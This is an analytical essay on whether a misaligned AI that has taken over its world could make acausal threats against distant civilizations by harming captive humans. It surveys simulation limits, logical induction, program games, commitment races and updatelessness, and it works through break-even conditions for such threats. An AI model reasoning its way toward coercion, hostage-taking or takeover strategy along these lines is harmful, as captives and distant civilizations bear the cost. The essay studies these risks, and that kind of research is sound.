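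Suppose a council of 101 members chose the target's policy, and 51 voted to refuse after a moving speech. If the simulation got one of those 51 members wrong, or left out the speech, it would probably predict that the target would give in. The detail the AI needs depends more on how close the decision was than on how complicated the civilization is.

Conditional policies are also hard to simulate. A target may refuse to give up a star but be willing to give up a planet, or its answer may depend on what it believes about threateners, including AIs like this one. The AI might be unable to answer some of these questions even if it had the target's complete code, no matter how much computation it used.

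Inaccurate simulations put some refusers at more risk of being threatened than others. Suppose a target would refuse, but the decision is close, and in the AI's simulations it refuses 60% of the time and complies 40% of the time. The AI can't tell from these runs what the real target would do, so it may reasonably assign a 40% chance to compliance. If hurting captives takes few resources, that is far above the probability at which a threat breaks even. A target whose people would refuse under almost any circumstances is much safer, because nearly every simulation correctly shows them refusing.

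### Finding one's distant counterparts

The most detailed dispute about modelling distant worlds is between Soares and Matolcsi, over trade. Under Matolcsi's proposal, a civilization that survived the invention of AI would reward misaligned AIs for sparing their humans, so the survivors would have to predict the AIs. In the hostage scenario, the AI also has to predict the survivors, so some of the arguments apply with the roles reversed.

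Soares objects that misaligned AIs would not all want paperclips. If 1% of humanity's branches survive, perhaps 1% end up full of paperclips, another 1% full of giant gold obelisks, and so on. The survivors would struggle to work out which AI killed their counterparts, and therefore what to offer it.

Matolcsi replies that the survivors would not need to identify any particular AI. They could simulate the creation of many misaligned AIs, see what each one valued, and give planets to each kind in proportion to how often it appeared. A commenter objected that if it takes 100 bits to specify an AI's values, there are far too many kinds to give planets to them all. Matolcsi answered that the survivors could use a quantum random event to choose one kind in each surviving branch. A kind of AI that takes over in one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the lost branches would then receive planets in one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the surviving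 ones. Since the survivors offer more planets than they ask for in return, the AI would still gain on average.

This only works if the survivors draw from roughly the right distribution, and Soares at first doubted that they could. He guessed that even after using the resources of whole stars, their picture of which civilizations fall might contain at least 50 more bits of uncertainty than physics does, and he thought 1,000 was quite possible. Each extra bit halves the share of payments that go to AIs that exist, so with 50 extra bits only about one payment in 10¹⁵ would reach a real one.

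Soares withdrew this objection after he and Matolcsi tried to agree on the terms of a bet. He accepted that the survivors could, in principle, watch for young civilizations in their own territory, wait until one was about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that AI as their sample. The AI would have arisen naturally, so the survivors would not need an accurate model of how such AIs arise. The AI would also have to be unable to tell that it was in this situation. Another commenter still disagreed, arguing that an ideal reasoner could use its observations to rule out nearly all simulated worlds.

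A threatener can also use sampling to learn what share of civilizations would pay, without identifying any of them. That share is all it needs to decide whether threats are profitable on average. Sampling may be enough to make a trade work, because if a payment meant for one AI goes to another, the survivors lose some planets but the average is still right. It is not enough to protect refusers, though. An AI that knows only that 40% of a class pays is in the same position as Alice with her ten Bobs, and it could threaten the whole class.

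Waiting for a real sample also works less well for a threatener. In Matolcsi's proposal, the AI under observation is barely able to take over its world and has to commit to sparing humans before it becomes much smarter. The survivors studying it are far more powerful than it is. A threatener that wanted a real sample of a mature target would have to let a civilization in its own territory build an AI and expand until it controlled comparable resources. It could study young civilizations much more easily, but the results would apply to mature ones only if civilizations fixed their policies on threats while young.

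Soares's point about obelisks applies directly to threats. A target willing to comply has to know what the threatener wants. If there are a hundred equally common kinds of threatener and the target can satisfy only one, it can choose fairly by picking at random, but each kind still gets what it wants only about one time in a hundred. A threat therefore yields less on average, and the AI needs a higher probability of compliance before the threat is worth making.

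### Seventy-five quantum events

Soares also argues that the survivors may occupy too little of the multiverse to offer much in a trade. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, different outcomes happen in different branches, and each branch has a weight that works much like a probability. Suppose humanity would have survived only if 75 quantum events, each with even odds, had all gone a particular way. The surviving branches then have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one part in 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors traded away everything they had, they would struggle to secure a single star for their counterparts.

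Soares chose the number 75 to mark this threshold, not to estimate humanity's chances. He thinks that for people who can already see an AI taking over, the branches in which they survive have far lower weight still. But he thinks 75 events would very likely be enough to change the outcome if they began fifty years earlier, because they could change which people were born.

Matolcsi thinks the chance of success from today is much higher than 2⁻⁷⁵. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt supported him with an argument about Soares. Greenblatt assumed that the risk of an AI takeover would be at least one in ten billion higher if Soares had never existed, because a much smaller effect would be surprising. Soares's birth may have depended on a single quantum event. If it did, one such event can change the risk by at least one in ten billion, which is vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares still guessed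 that saving a doomed Earth today would take more than 75 events, though he had not thought about it in detail.

For threats, a low branch weight makes payment less valuable. If the AI cares about how much of the multiverse it fills with paperclips, it should multiply the payment *G* by *f*, the weight of the target's branches relative to its own. It still bears the whole cost *C* of hurting its captives. The condition for a worthwhile threat becomes

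*p* > *C* / (*fG* + *C*).

Suppose *C* is a thousandth of *G*. The break-even probability is then about 0.1% when the two sides have equal weight, and it rises to 50% if the target's branches have a thousandth of the AI's weight. If they have one ten-billionth of the AI's weight, the AI needs to be more than 99.99999% certain that the target will give in. At a ratio of 2⁻⁷⁵, threats are practically pointless.

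This gives some protection to the civilizations that the AI could model best. Branches that split from its own recently contain many of the same people, whose brains it can examine, but on Soares's view very few of those branches survive. There may be many more survivors on branches that split off long ago, but the AI knows much less about them. Soares describes the same trade-off for survivors who want to rescue others, and adds that survivors on distant branches would have trouble telling populations that died from populations that never existed. This doesn't protect a civilization in the AI's own branch that is too far away to reach, because its weight is the same as the AI's.

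### Predicting a policy without a full simulation

A threatener may not need to simulate its target. Greenblatt argues that Matolcsi's trade should work with any AI that has a sensible decision theory and cares about resources roughly in proportion to their amount, as long as the survivors can predict its actions accurately enough. The method of prediction doesn't matter, and the same is true for threats. The reason for refusing threats may be so simple that the threatener can foresee a refusal without knowing its target's history.

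Matolcsi accepts that prediction could replace simulation for some AIs, but he expects it to take similar resources. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that survivors would need some kind of simulation to learn what misaligned AIs value and which of them spare humans. He is also unsure whether anyone could accurately predict a complex agent without creating something much like a simulation of it. He treats the resources needed as small compared with the planets that the survivors would hand over. That is reasonable for studying young AIs, but not for studying a target that had thought for a million years with the output of whole stars.

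Soares's gas example helps show when a shortcut would work. Nobody can say where each particle is, but a student can calculate the pressure from the volume, temperature and amount of gas, because pressure averages over an enormous number of collisions. Refusal is similarly predictable if many independent influences lead a civilization to it and no single one is essential. This may often be true of refusing plain threats. But a civilization may adopt its policy on threats only once, through a single AI, rather than by averaging over many decisions. A small detail of that AI's design could then matter a great deal.

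The AI would also find it hard to check its shortcuts. Weather forecasters can improve because they find out the next day whether it rained. The AI gets no such feedback, so it cannot learn from experience that it overestimates how often its targets give in. It could test its method on simulated human histories, or on small AIs that it builds and runs in full, but it would have to assume that the results hold for minds far larger than any it can run. That seems fairly safe for a target that follows a short rule against giving in, but it is much less safe for one whose policy came out of a long deliberation that the AI cannot repeat.

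The difficulty of simulation therefore does not make refusal unpredictable in general, and an AI with planets full of computers could probably recognize the most robust refusers with little computation. For close decisions and conditional policies, it would have to rely on the share of similar civilizations that give in, unless a mistake would be serious enough to justify further modelling. Its predictions would be least reliable early on. Greenblatt notes that AIs may not yet be very good at prediction during a takeover and just afterwards, when sparing humans requires the greatest sacrifice from them. He raises this as a problem for trade, but an AI that fixed its threats at that stage would be relying on the same poor predictions.

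## The view that logical uncertainty remains however much is computed

Suppose the AI had a perfect copy of the program that sets a distant civilization's policy on threats, along with all of the program's inputs. It would not need to simulate the civilization's history or guess its starting conditions. It might still not know whether the civilization refuses, because it could have the program without knowing the program's output. On this view, more computing reduces this uncertainty but, for some targets, never eliminates it. The formal results behind the view come from papers in logic and game theory that do not discuss hostages, so judging how far they apply here requires some care.

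### Having a program without knowing its output

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an observer who knows a computer's algorithm but is unsure what it will output. The input may come from a coin toss she didn't see, in which case her uncertainty is empirical and she can only resolve it by looking. Or the computer may be working out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, a calculation she hasn't done. That uncertainty is logical, and she can resolve it by thinking, since the answer already follows from what she knows.

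Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for logical uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then in formal logic "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't worked out the digit should give it about a 10% chance of being a 7.

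A target could be unpredictable in the same way. For example, it might pay if a certain very late digit of π is a 7 and refuse otherwise, where finding that digit would take all its computers a thousand years. An AI with the target's code knows this rule, but unless it finds a shortcut or does a comparable amount of work, it can only give the target a 10% chance of paying. An AI with Alice's break-even point of one third would not threaten this target. One that breaks even at 0.1% would, despite a 90% chance that the target refuses.

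No sensible civilization would decide this way, but a target's AI might weigh millions of arguments, each depending on earlier ones, and its decision could be just as hard to predict from its code.

### What no prediction method can do

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever, a question known as the halting problem. For any program, someone could write a target that first runs that program and then pays, so the target pays if and only if the program stops. If a method could tell, for every target, whether it would pay, that method would also solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

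Rice's theorem extends this to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. No general method can decide which programs have such a property. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, design programs that have to evaluate other programs. Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether another program's output depends on its private coin tosses, so their programs instead check whether the other program reads its coin tosses at all, which is easy to observe. A threatener likewise cannot decide in general whether a program would ever pay, but it could look for simple features that guarantee refusal, such as the absence of any instruction to hand something over.

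These theorems show only that no single method is right about every program. A method could still be right about nearly all the programs that civilizations actually build. If a target's whole program is the instruction "refuse", anyone who reads it can predict the target's decision. The theorems also depend on programs that might run forever. If the AI knows that a target reaches its decision within a year of computing, it can run the program for that long and see the result. In practice, the AI is more likely to run short of time and computers than to meet a question that has no computable answer.

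A version of the argument still works when time is limited. Suppose the AI's method takes at most a day to predict any target. A target that can compute for a little longer could run the method on its own program and do the opposite of what it predicts, so the method is wrong about that target. If the AI allows itself two days, a target with three can do the same. But such a target has to know the AI's method and want to be unpredictable. A refuser wants to be predictable, so it would have no reason to write the programs that make perfect prediction impossible.

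### A market in unproved statements

An AI that cannot finish a calculation needs a sensible way to estimate the result. Garrabrant, Soares, Critch and colleagues offer a standard for such estimates called *logical induction*. They imagine a stock market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price each day is the reasoner's current probability that the statement is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly publishes the statements it proves.

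Each trader is a program that reads the prices and places orders. The time it takes to choose its orders on day *n* can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the prover publishes the statement, the trader makes 50 cents on each share it buys, so its profit grows without limit although it only ever risked a limited sum.

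The general definition of exploitation follows this example. Let *W* be any way of labelling statements true or false that fits what the prover has published by day *n*, and let *V*(*n*, *W*) be what the trader's holdings on day *n* would be worth if *W* were correct. The trader exploits the market if the values *V*(*n*, *W*), taken over all days and all such labellings, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no trader of the permitted kind can exploit it. Inconsistent prices can be exploited as well as inaccurate ones. If a statement and its negation together cost much less than a dollar, a trader can buy both and profit without knowing what they mean.

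Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable procedure can meet the criterion. It goes through a list of all the permitted traders, gives them budgets that limit their losses, and merges them into one trader, with less weight on those later in the list. On day *n* it chooses prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because each trader's orders must change continuously with prices. The merged trader's gains never add up to more than a dollar, so it cannot exploit the market. If any permitted trader could exploit the market, the merged trader could too, so none of them can.

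In the limit, every price converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. Provable statements end up at $1 and refutable ones at zero. Waiting for proofs would be an easy way to get these results, but the market also learns patterns before the proofs arrive. In one example, a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general, and each run takes far longer than the one before. Eventually, the market's price on day *n* for the claim that the *n*th run will output 0, 1 or 2 is close to $1, even if that run would not finish until long afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

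This supports the view that a superintelligence would be good at predicting responses to threats. Suppose an AI can quickly write out a long series of target programs, all of which refuse after longer and longer deliberations. A logical inductor, meaning any reasoner that meets the criterion, would come to expect each refusal well before it could run the program. Likewise, if every program in such a series eventually halts, it learns to expect them to halt. If none ever does, it learns not to expect any to halt within a given time, however long. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that accurate beliefs are possible for large classes of well-behaved programs, even though no method works for all programs.

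The theory also covers sequences of statements that look random to every test the market's traders could apply. If a fraction *p* of the statements are true, the market learns to price each one at about *p*. It gives a very late digit of π a 10% chance of being a 7 until it has the resources to settle the question, when the price moves to $1 or zero. Suppose that 3% of some large class of slow-running targets would give in to a threat, and that no quick test picks them out. The AI would then assign each target a 3% chance of giving in, which is the best estimate it can make without running them and is well above a break-even point of 0.1%.

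If the AI has the code for many targets, it can check some of its predictions by running the quicker targets to the end. These checks matter because, by one of the theorems, a logical inductor's average error goes to zero on any series of cases in which a fast program can learn how earlier cases turned out before the next prediction is due. The theorem doesn't guarantee this when every target's deliberation is too long to run.

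### No date by which a belief must be right

Nearly all these guarantees concern the long run. When Garrabrant and colleagues write that a market learns something "in a timely manner", they mean that for any margin of error, its prices stay within that margin after some day, which can be arbitrarily late. Because the criterion only forbids unlimited profit, a market could have absurd prices for its first million days and still satisfy it.

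They also prove that no general schedule of convergence is computable. Suppose a computable function took any statement and any margin, and returned a day after which the statement's price would be within that margin of $1 if the statement were provable. We could then decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking its price against the function for smaller and smaller margins. If a proof exists, the search finds it. If none exists, the price settles somewhere below $1, so for a small enough margin it will be outside that margin after the day the function gave, which shows that there is no proof. No general method for deciding provability exists, so the function can't exist either.

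An AI therefore has no general formula for how long it must think about a target before its estimate is good enough to decide whether to threaten. Suppose an AI breaks even on a threat if the target has a 0.1% chance of giving in. If it fixes its policy while only 99% sure of a refusal, it will make the threat, even though its confidence would provably approach certainty with more computation.

A real superintelligence might well reach accurate beliefs quickly, though the theory doesn't guarantee that it would. The theorem rules out a computable deadline that covers every provable statement, but the AI may have much better information about the particular program it is studying. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their own procedure as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The procedure uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to select which questions to work on,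 whereas a superintelligence could concentrate on the one target it cared about.

### When each side tries to predict the other

Mutual prediction creates a different problem from the digit of π, which anyone could find with enough computation. Suppose the AI simulates the target and threatens it if the simulated target pays, while the target simulates the AI and pays if the simulated AI threatens. Each simulation then has to contain another, so a larger computer can simulate more levels but never reaches an answer. Critch wants to avoid this regress by using proofs.

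Game theorists study a simplified version of this situation called a program game. Each player submits a program, which receives the other programs' source code and then chooses the player's move. The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The simplest solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. This avoids a regress because the program only has to compare two texts. But Cooper and colleagues point out that two slightly different versions of this program would defect against each other. Civilizations that have never been in contact are unlikely to write identical code.

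A more flexible solution relies on proofs. Barasz and colleagues in 2014 studied a program called FairBot, which roughly cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true", it can prove *x*. Let *x* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *x* were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and each FairBot finds that proof.

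FairBot in this form may have to search through infinitely many proofs. In 2019, Critch published a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which shows that programs that only search for proofs up to a certain length can cooperate in the same way if the limit is high enough. Cooper and colleagues see a practical problem with the whole approach, because it may be hard or impossible to prove anything about the output of an opponent like a large neural network.

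Caspar Oesterheld's solution, also from 2019, keeps simulation but ensures that it stops. His program cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the simulations nest inside each other until one of the simulated programs cooperates without running a further simulation. The program simulating that one then cooperates too, as does every program further up the chain, so two such programs always cooperate.

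With ε = 0.01, each level has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain has 1/0.01 = 100 levels on average, counting the original program. Half of all chains end within 69 levels, and about one in 150 goes past 500. The drawback is that the program also cooperates 1% of the time with an opponent that always defects. Lowering ε to 0.001 would reduce this to 0.1% but increase the average depth to 1,000 levels.

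Cooper and colleagues do not consider acausal threats, but their rule is easy to adapt to them. The result depends on what each side does when it doesn't simulate the other. Suppose the AI makes no threat in that case and the target refuses. Every chain then produces refusals and no threats, because a target that sees no threat refuses and an AI that sees a refusal makes no threat. Now suppose the AI threatens when it doesn't simulate the target, while the target still refuses by default. A chain that ends with the AI produces threats and payments at every level, and one that ends with the target produces refusals and no threats. With ε = 0.01, the AI threatens about half the time and the target refuses about half the time. Because the two sides run their simulations separately and with different coin tosses, the AI threatens a target that refuses in about a quarter of cases. Captives suffer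 in those cases even though both sides have escaped the regress and simulated the other's program without error.

The method also may never stop when there are more than two players. If each program simulates two others with probability 0.99, it starts 1.98 new simulations on average. Each of those starts 1.98 more, which makes over 900 at the tenth level. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw a random number that fixes how many levels it will use. The program then controls the random numbers that the programs it simulates receive, so that each of them uses fewer levels. This works best if all the players share one source of random numbers, which distant civilizations have no way to do. Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared source, simulation cannot achieve everything that programs comparing each other's text can.

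The AI can also avoid the regress by estimating the probability that the target will refuse, without simulating it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor can form reasonable beliefs even about statements that refer to its own beliefs. In their example, a friend with a brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. A probability of 80% or more at that time would make the claim false, and a lower one would make it true. A logical inductor that faces a long series of such claims settles on probabilities very close to 80%. A target could put the AI in the same position by refusing exactly when the AI gives refusal a probability below 80%. The AI could avoid contradicting itself, but it would never become sure whether the target would refuse.

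### Why these solutions don't reach distant civilizations

FairBot, Critch's bounded theorem and Oesterheld's simulations all assume that each player can read the other's program. Companies might arrange this for AI systems that do business with each other, but civilizations that can never exchange a signal cannot arrange it. Oesterheld told the podcast host Daniel Filan that being able to read one another's source code is an "extreme case", and that he expects the real situation with AI systems to be "very fuzzy".

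An AI that has to guess its target's code can only prove things about its guesses. Suppose it considers 1,000 programs that the target might be running, all equally likely, and proves that 990 of them refuse and 10 give in. It has no logical uncertainty left, but it still assigns a 1% probability to the target giving in, which makes a threat worthwhile if the AI breaks even at 0.1%. The target, likewise, can respond only to its guess about the AI's program.

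Even when both sides can read everything, the theory doesn't single out refusal. The economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that program games have a very wide range of equilibria, meaning sets of programs from which no player gains by switching alone. Roughly, any outcome can be an equilibrium if each player does at least as well as the worst the others could force on it. Alice could leave Bob with nothing by pressing her button, so he does better than that whether he keeps his $10,000 or pays her $1,000. Alice can always keep her own $10,000 by doing nothing, and she has at least that much in both cases. So there is one equilibrium in which Bob pays and another in which Alice leaves him alone, and they can't work out in advance which of the two programs to write just by reading each other's code.

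In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that new ways to reach good equilibria usually create other kinds of equilibria too, which tends to make the outcome harder to predict. He also notes that people have had a long time to develop conventions, such as which side to pass on in the street. He finds it harder to say what AI systems would do if they faced such a choice for the first time without having learned to play against each other. Civilizations that can never meet have no shared history from which a convention could develop, so each would have to work one out separately, as Critch hopes they would.

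### Refusing outright and reasoning about the threatener

How much of this matters depends on how the target decides. A civilization might refuse every threat without modelling who made it or why. Its program would ignore its input and return the same answer each time, which an AI with the code could see almost at once. The AI would need no nested simulations, because the target never simulates it, and the halting problem would not be an obstacle, because the program stops after a single step. The only remaining uncertainty would be empirical, about whether the civilization really runs this program.

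A target that reasons about the threatener is much harder to predict. Suppose it gives in to AIs that have committed irrevocably to carrying out their threats and refuses all others. The AI wants to commit only if the target would give in, and the target gives in only if it concludes that the AI has committed. Both predict correctly if the AI commits and the target gives in, or if the AI doesn't commit and the target would refuse. The AI can think harder and confirm that both outcomes are consistent, but this doesn't tell it which one will happen. The target's program has a definite output, but that output may depend on small details, such as which possibility the target considers first or when it stops thinking.

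The victim in Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case also reasons this way, since refusing is his better policy only if the blackmailer is accurate enough. A target that follows this argument has to estimate how accurate the AI is, and it may give in if it thinks the AI makes too many mistakes. To predict the target, the AI therefore needs to know that estimate. If the target is very confident in the AI's accuracy, it refuses, which the AI can foresee fairly easily, but if the target has doubts, the AI may have to work through all the target's reasoning to find out whether they are enough to make it give in.

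A civilization could reason about threats for a million years and then replace that reasoning with a flat rule. An AI that had the final program would not need to repeat the deliberation, but one that had only an earlier version would need to predict how it ended.

However, a flat rule can prevent useful cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that always defects is perfectly predictable, but FairBot never cooperates with it. A civilization that turned down every offer from a distant AI would be just as easy to predict, but it would lose all the trades that might have saved captives. To keep those trades, it has to distinguish threats from offers, which requires modelling the AI in doubtful cases. It can still refuse plain threats without modelling the AI, and logical uncertainty is then little excuse for the AI to predict wrongly. A threatener can simplify its own decision in the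 same way, by fixing its policy without modelling its targets.

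## The view that some AIs would threaten without predicting at all

An AI that commits to its threats without modelling its targets will threaten some civilizations that refuse, however well it could have predicted their refusal. Difficulties with simulation and logical uncertainty limit what an AI can find out, but even an AI that predicts very well might decide to ignore its predictions. It would then harm its captives whenever a target didn't give in, even if it had always known that the target would refuse, so more computing power would not protect the captives. It is not obvious why an AI would adopt this policy, since it would use resources on threats that it could have known would fail.

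### What an unconditional threat could gain

Alice gains $1,000 if a Bob pays, but she loses $500 if he refuses and she carries out her threat. Suppose she can predict perfectly whether each Bob will pay. She can threaten only those she expects to pay, or she can threaten them all.

| | The target is a payer | The target is a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens only if she predicts payment** | +$1,000 | $0 |
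| **Alice threatens regardless** | +$1,000 | −$500 |

If every Bob's policy is fixed, Alice never gains by ignoring her predictions and threatening everyone, and she loses $500 on each Bob who refuses. With twenty Bobs who pay and eighty who refuse, she makes $20,000 if she threatens only those she predicts will pay, and loses $20,000 if she threatens all hundred.

Threatening without predicting can pay only if it makes some Bobs give in who would otherwise refuse. Suppose some of the eighty would refuse an Alice who spares refusers, because refusing her costs them nothing. Faced with an Alice who is certain to press the button, they would rather lose $1,000 than $10,000, so they give in. If thirty of the eighty reason like this, the unconditional Alice collects $50,000 and spends $25,000, which leaves her $5,000 ahead of the Alice who predicts. She comes out ahead if more than a third of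 the eighty give in. If carrying out a threat cost her only a thousandth of the payment, she would need only one of them to give in.

An AI that threatens regardless therefore still relies on a prediction, but about targets as a group. It has to expect enough of them to work out that it ignores their refusals, and to give in for that reason. Even if it is right, the other fifty Bobs lose everything.

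A Bob who always pays loses $1,000 whether Alice predicts or threatens unconditionally. A Bob who always refuses loses nothing to an Alice who predicts and $10,000 to one who threatens unconditionally, so refusing is better as long as fewer than one Alice in ten is unconditional. Bob could apparently do better still by paying only the unconditional ones, which would reduce his loss to them to $1,000. But Alice has a reason to become unconditional only because some Bobs have this policy.

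### The race to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Kokotajlo described how agents could come to make threats like these. He calls these agents consequentialists, using the word more narrowly than philosophers do. They choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, even if somebody arranged them maliciously. Such an agent is a bully, because it will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. It is also a coward, because it gives in to credible threats unless it has enough of a reputation to protect.

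When two such agents meet, the one that commits first has a large advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and a driver who swerves loses to one who doesn't. If one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other can only swerve or crash.

For Kokotajlo, which agent commits first depends on what each has learned. Clock time can't settle the order between civilizations that can never exchange a signal. Each agent learns about the others as it thinks and makes commitments along the way, and a consequentialist adapts to whatever commitments it has learned about so far. Suppose a civilization ten billion years ago studied a certain kind of AI in detail before deciding how to respond to it. An AI of that kind takes over its world tomorrow and fixes its policy the same day, without having thought about any such civilization. The AI has still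 committed first, because the civilization's choice took account of the AI's but not the other way around.

An agent that wants to be first in this sense has to commit while it still knows little, which makes it more likely to commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to let a pot of money grow or end the game by taking the larger share. Both do well if they let the pot grow for a long time, but each would like to end the game just before the other does. Agents would likewise do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner.

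He gives an example in which two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair division. When they meet many years later, each is committed to punishing requests that the other considers fair, and they go to war.

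Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining makes the pressure worse, because other agents may be observing an agent's thoughts and deciding on that basis. Bluffing is then impossible, and an agent that keeps thinking risks learning something it will have to adapt to. A commenter on the post found a possible limit on this pressure in a 2009 discussion. An agent that follows a logical decision theory can't simply decide to think less than its opponents, because opponents who reason like it may make the same decision. However, this restrains an AI only if it believes that its targets reason much like it does.

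### Would a capable AI be so foolish?

One objection is that any AI able to take over a world would foresee these disasters and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the AI would weigh the advantage of committing early against its wish to think longer, but that this advantage would lead it to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. When it commits, it may therefore be less wise than its human critics, at least in the ways that matter. Even an AI wiser than humans could make mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

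He also considers whether an AI that fell for this argument would fall for many other bad arguments for acting before it is too late, and so be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes so but would not count on it, because an AI that never discovers its mistakes about distant civilizations could have poor judgement about them and still have good judgement about engineering and war, where it soon discovers its mistakes.

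Others point out that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo answers that humans can hardly bind themselves to commitments, whereas an AI can do so by altering its code. As a toddler, one of his friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have made any commitment she liked. He also notes that brutal threats are more common among humans where there is anarchy. In a later comment, he observes that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most places because governments suppress it; civilizations that can never meet have no government over them.

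Yudkowsky's answer to commitment races was that a target can give in just rarely enough to make a threat unprofitable, no matter when the threatener committed to it. Kokotajlo agrees that agents who reason this way would probably handle the problem well, though he says they are not consequentialists in his sense. But he doubts that the AIs people build will reason this way. Developers might give an AI one of the standard decision theories, or it might pick one up from its surroundings early on, before it has good judgment. These theories work well for an agent on its own and often well enough among others, so the AI might have no reason to abandon them before it began to think about commitments.

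Another commenter recommended conditional commitments, such as a promise to retaliate unless the agent later discovers that retaliating would be a mistake. Kokotajlo replied that the agent would still have to choose the exceptions, which could take a very long time. Meanwhile, it might realize that some kind of agent would threaten it no matter what it committed to. A coward would then add an exception for that agent, as Bob does when he gives in only to unconditional Alices.

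The appeal of these threats depends on whom the AI expects to face. Kokotajlo thinks the incentive to make them is very strong for an AI that is confident it will meet consequentialists. The incentive reverses if the AI expects many agents with defences against exploitation, because most of its threats would waste resources. If advanced civilizations converge on refusal, an AI that knew this would have little reason to threaten without predicting. But it would have to find this out before it committed, and committing sooner gives it an advantage in the race.

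Kokotajlo is optimistic overall and says in the original post that he isn't certain commitment races are a big problem. DiGiovanni expects such commitments to be rare, since he thinks an agent would take the risk only if it had rather extreme values and little to lose. He allows that a misaligned AI might be like that, and the AI in the hostage scenario does have little to lose.

### Acting on what looked best beforehand

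An AI might seem able to avoid the race by thinking for as long as it likes and then doing what it would have wanted to commit to at the start. Decision theorists call this *updatelessness*, which means still following the policy that looked best before one learned certain facts.

Soto explains it with a puzzle about a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, someone asks an agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Once an agent has seen heads, it can only lose by paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth

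½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450

on average. An updateless agent therefore pays after heads, and it doesn't need to have promised anything.

An updateless agent can also set aside a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even, or a fact about another agent's policy. An updateless target could learn that an AI threatens regardless and still refuse, because refusing seemed like the better policy before it learned this. For the same reason, an updateless AI could learn that a target refuses and still harm its captives.

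DiGiovanni accepts that updatelessness might prevent some ill-informed commitments. If an agent hadn't thought of some fair way to divide things, it could adopt that method later, since its earlier self would have wanted it to. But he argues that this doesn't end the race. Two updateless agents each avoid letting their decision depend on what the other demands, because doing so would weaken their bargaining position. This puts them back in a game of Chicken in which both drivers choose at the same moment. Each has a reason to drive straight if, before learning anything about the other, it expected the other would probably swerve. Nothing ensures that they began with the same prior, so both may drive straight.

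Suppose Alice's prior is that 40% of the Bobs who would otherwise refuse will give in to an unconditional threat. Because this is more than a third, she commits to threatening unconditionally. Bob's prior is that only 5% of Alices are unconditional, which is less than a tenth, so he prefers always refusing to always paying. He makes no exceptions because they might encourage more threats. Alice spends $500 and Bob loses $10,000, even though each may know the other's policy perfectly by the time she presses the button.

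DiGiovanni also doubts that an agent could easily convince others that it was updateless. In most situations, agents do well by using everything they know, so others will probably expect them to do that. If an AI's targets don't believe that it makes threats regardless of how they would respond, it gains nothing from doing so, though it still harms the captives. He puts more hope in safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off and could make failed threats less harmful.

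Soto reaches a similar conclusion by considering what an agent gives up when it learns. Information helps an agent act well, but if its decisions depend on that information, others may be able to exploit the dependence. An agent can be exploitable in this way without seeing its opponent's move, because it may work out what the opponent will do by thinking about the incentives in the game. It might therefore commit to being aggressive after only a few seconds' thought. Abram Demski, who worked on the problem with Soto, describes two updateless agents as racing to make "the most uninformed decision".

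An agent could try learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. Soto argues that the same problem then arises in choosing the facts. If the agent's way of choosing depends on what it has learned, others can exploit that, and if it doesn't, the agent is being updateless again. He allows that some kinds of knowledge may be safe to acquire, and that superintelligences may notice this before they get caught in a commitment race. But he thinks it less than 50% likely that most of them will settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or that they will easily coordinate without falling into such races.

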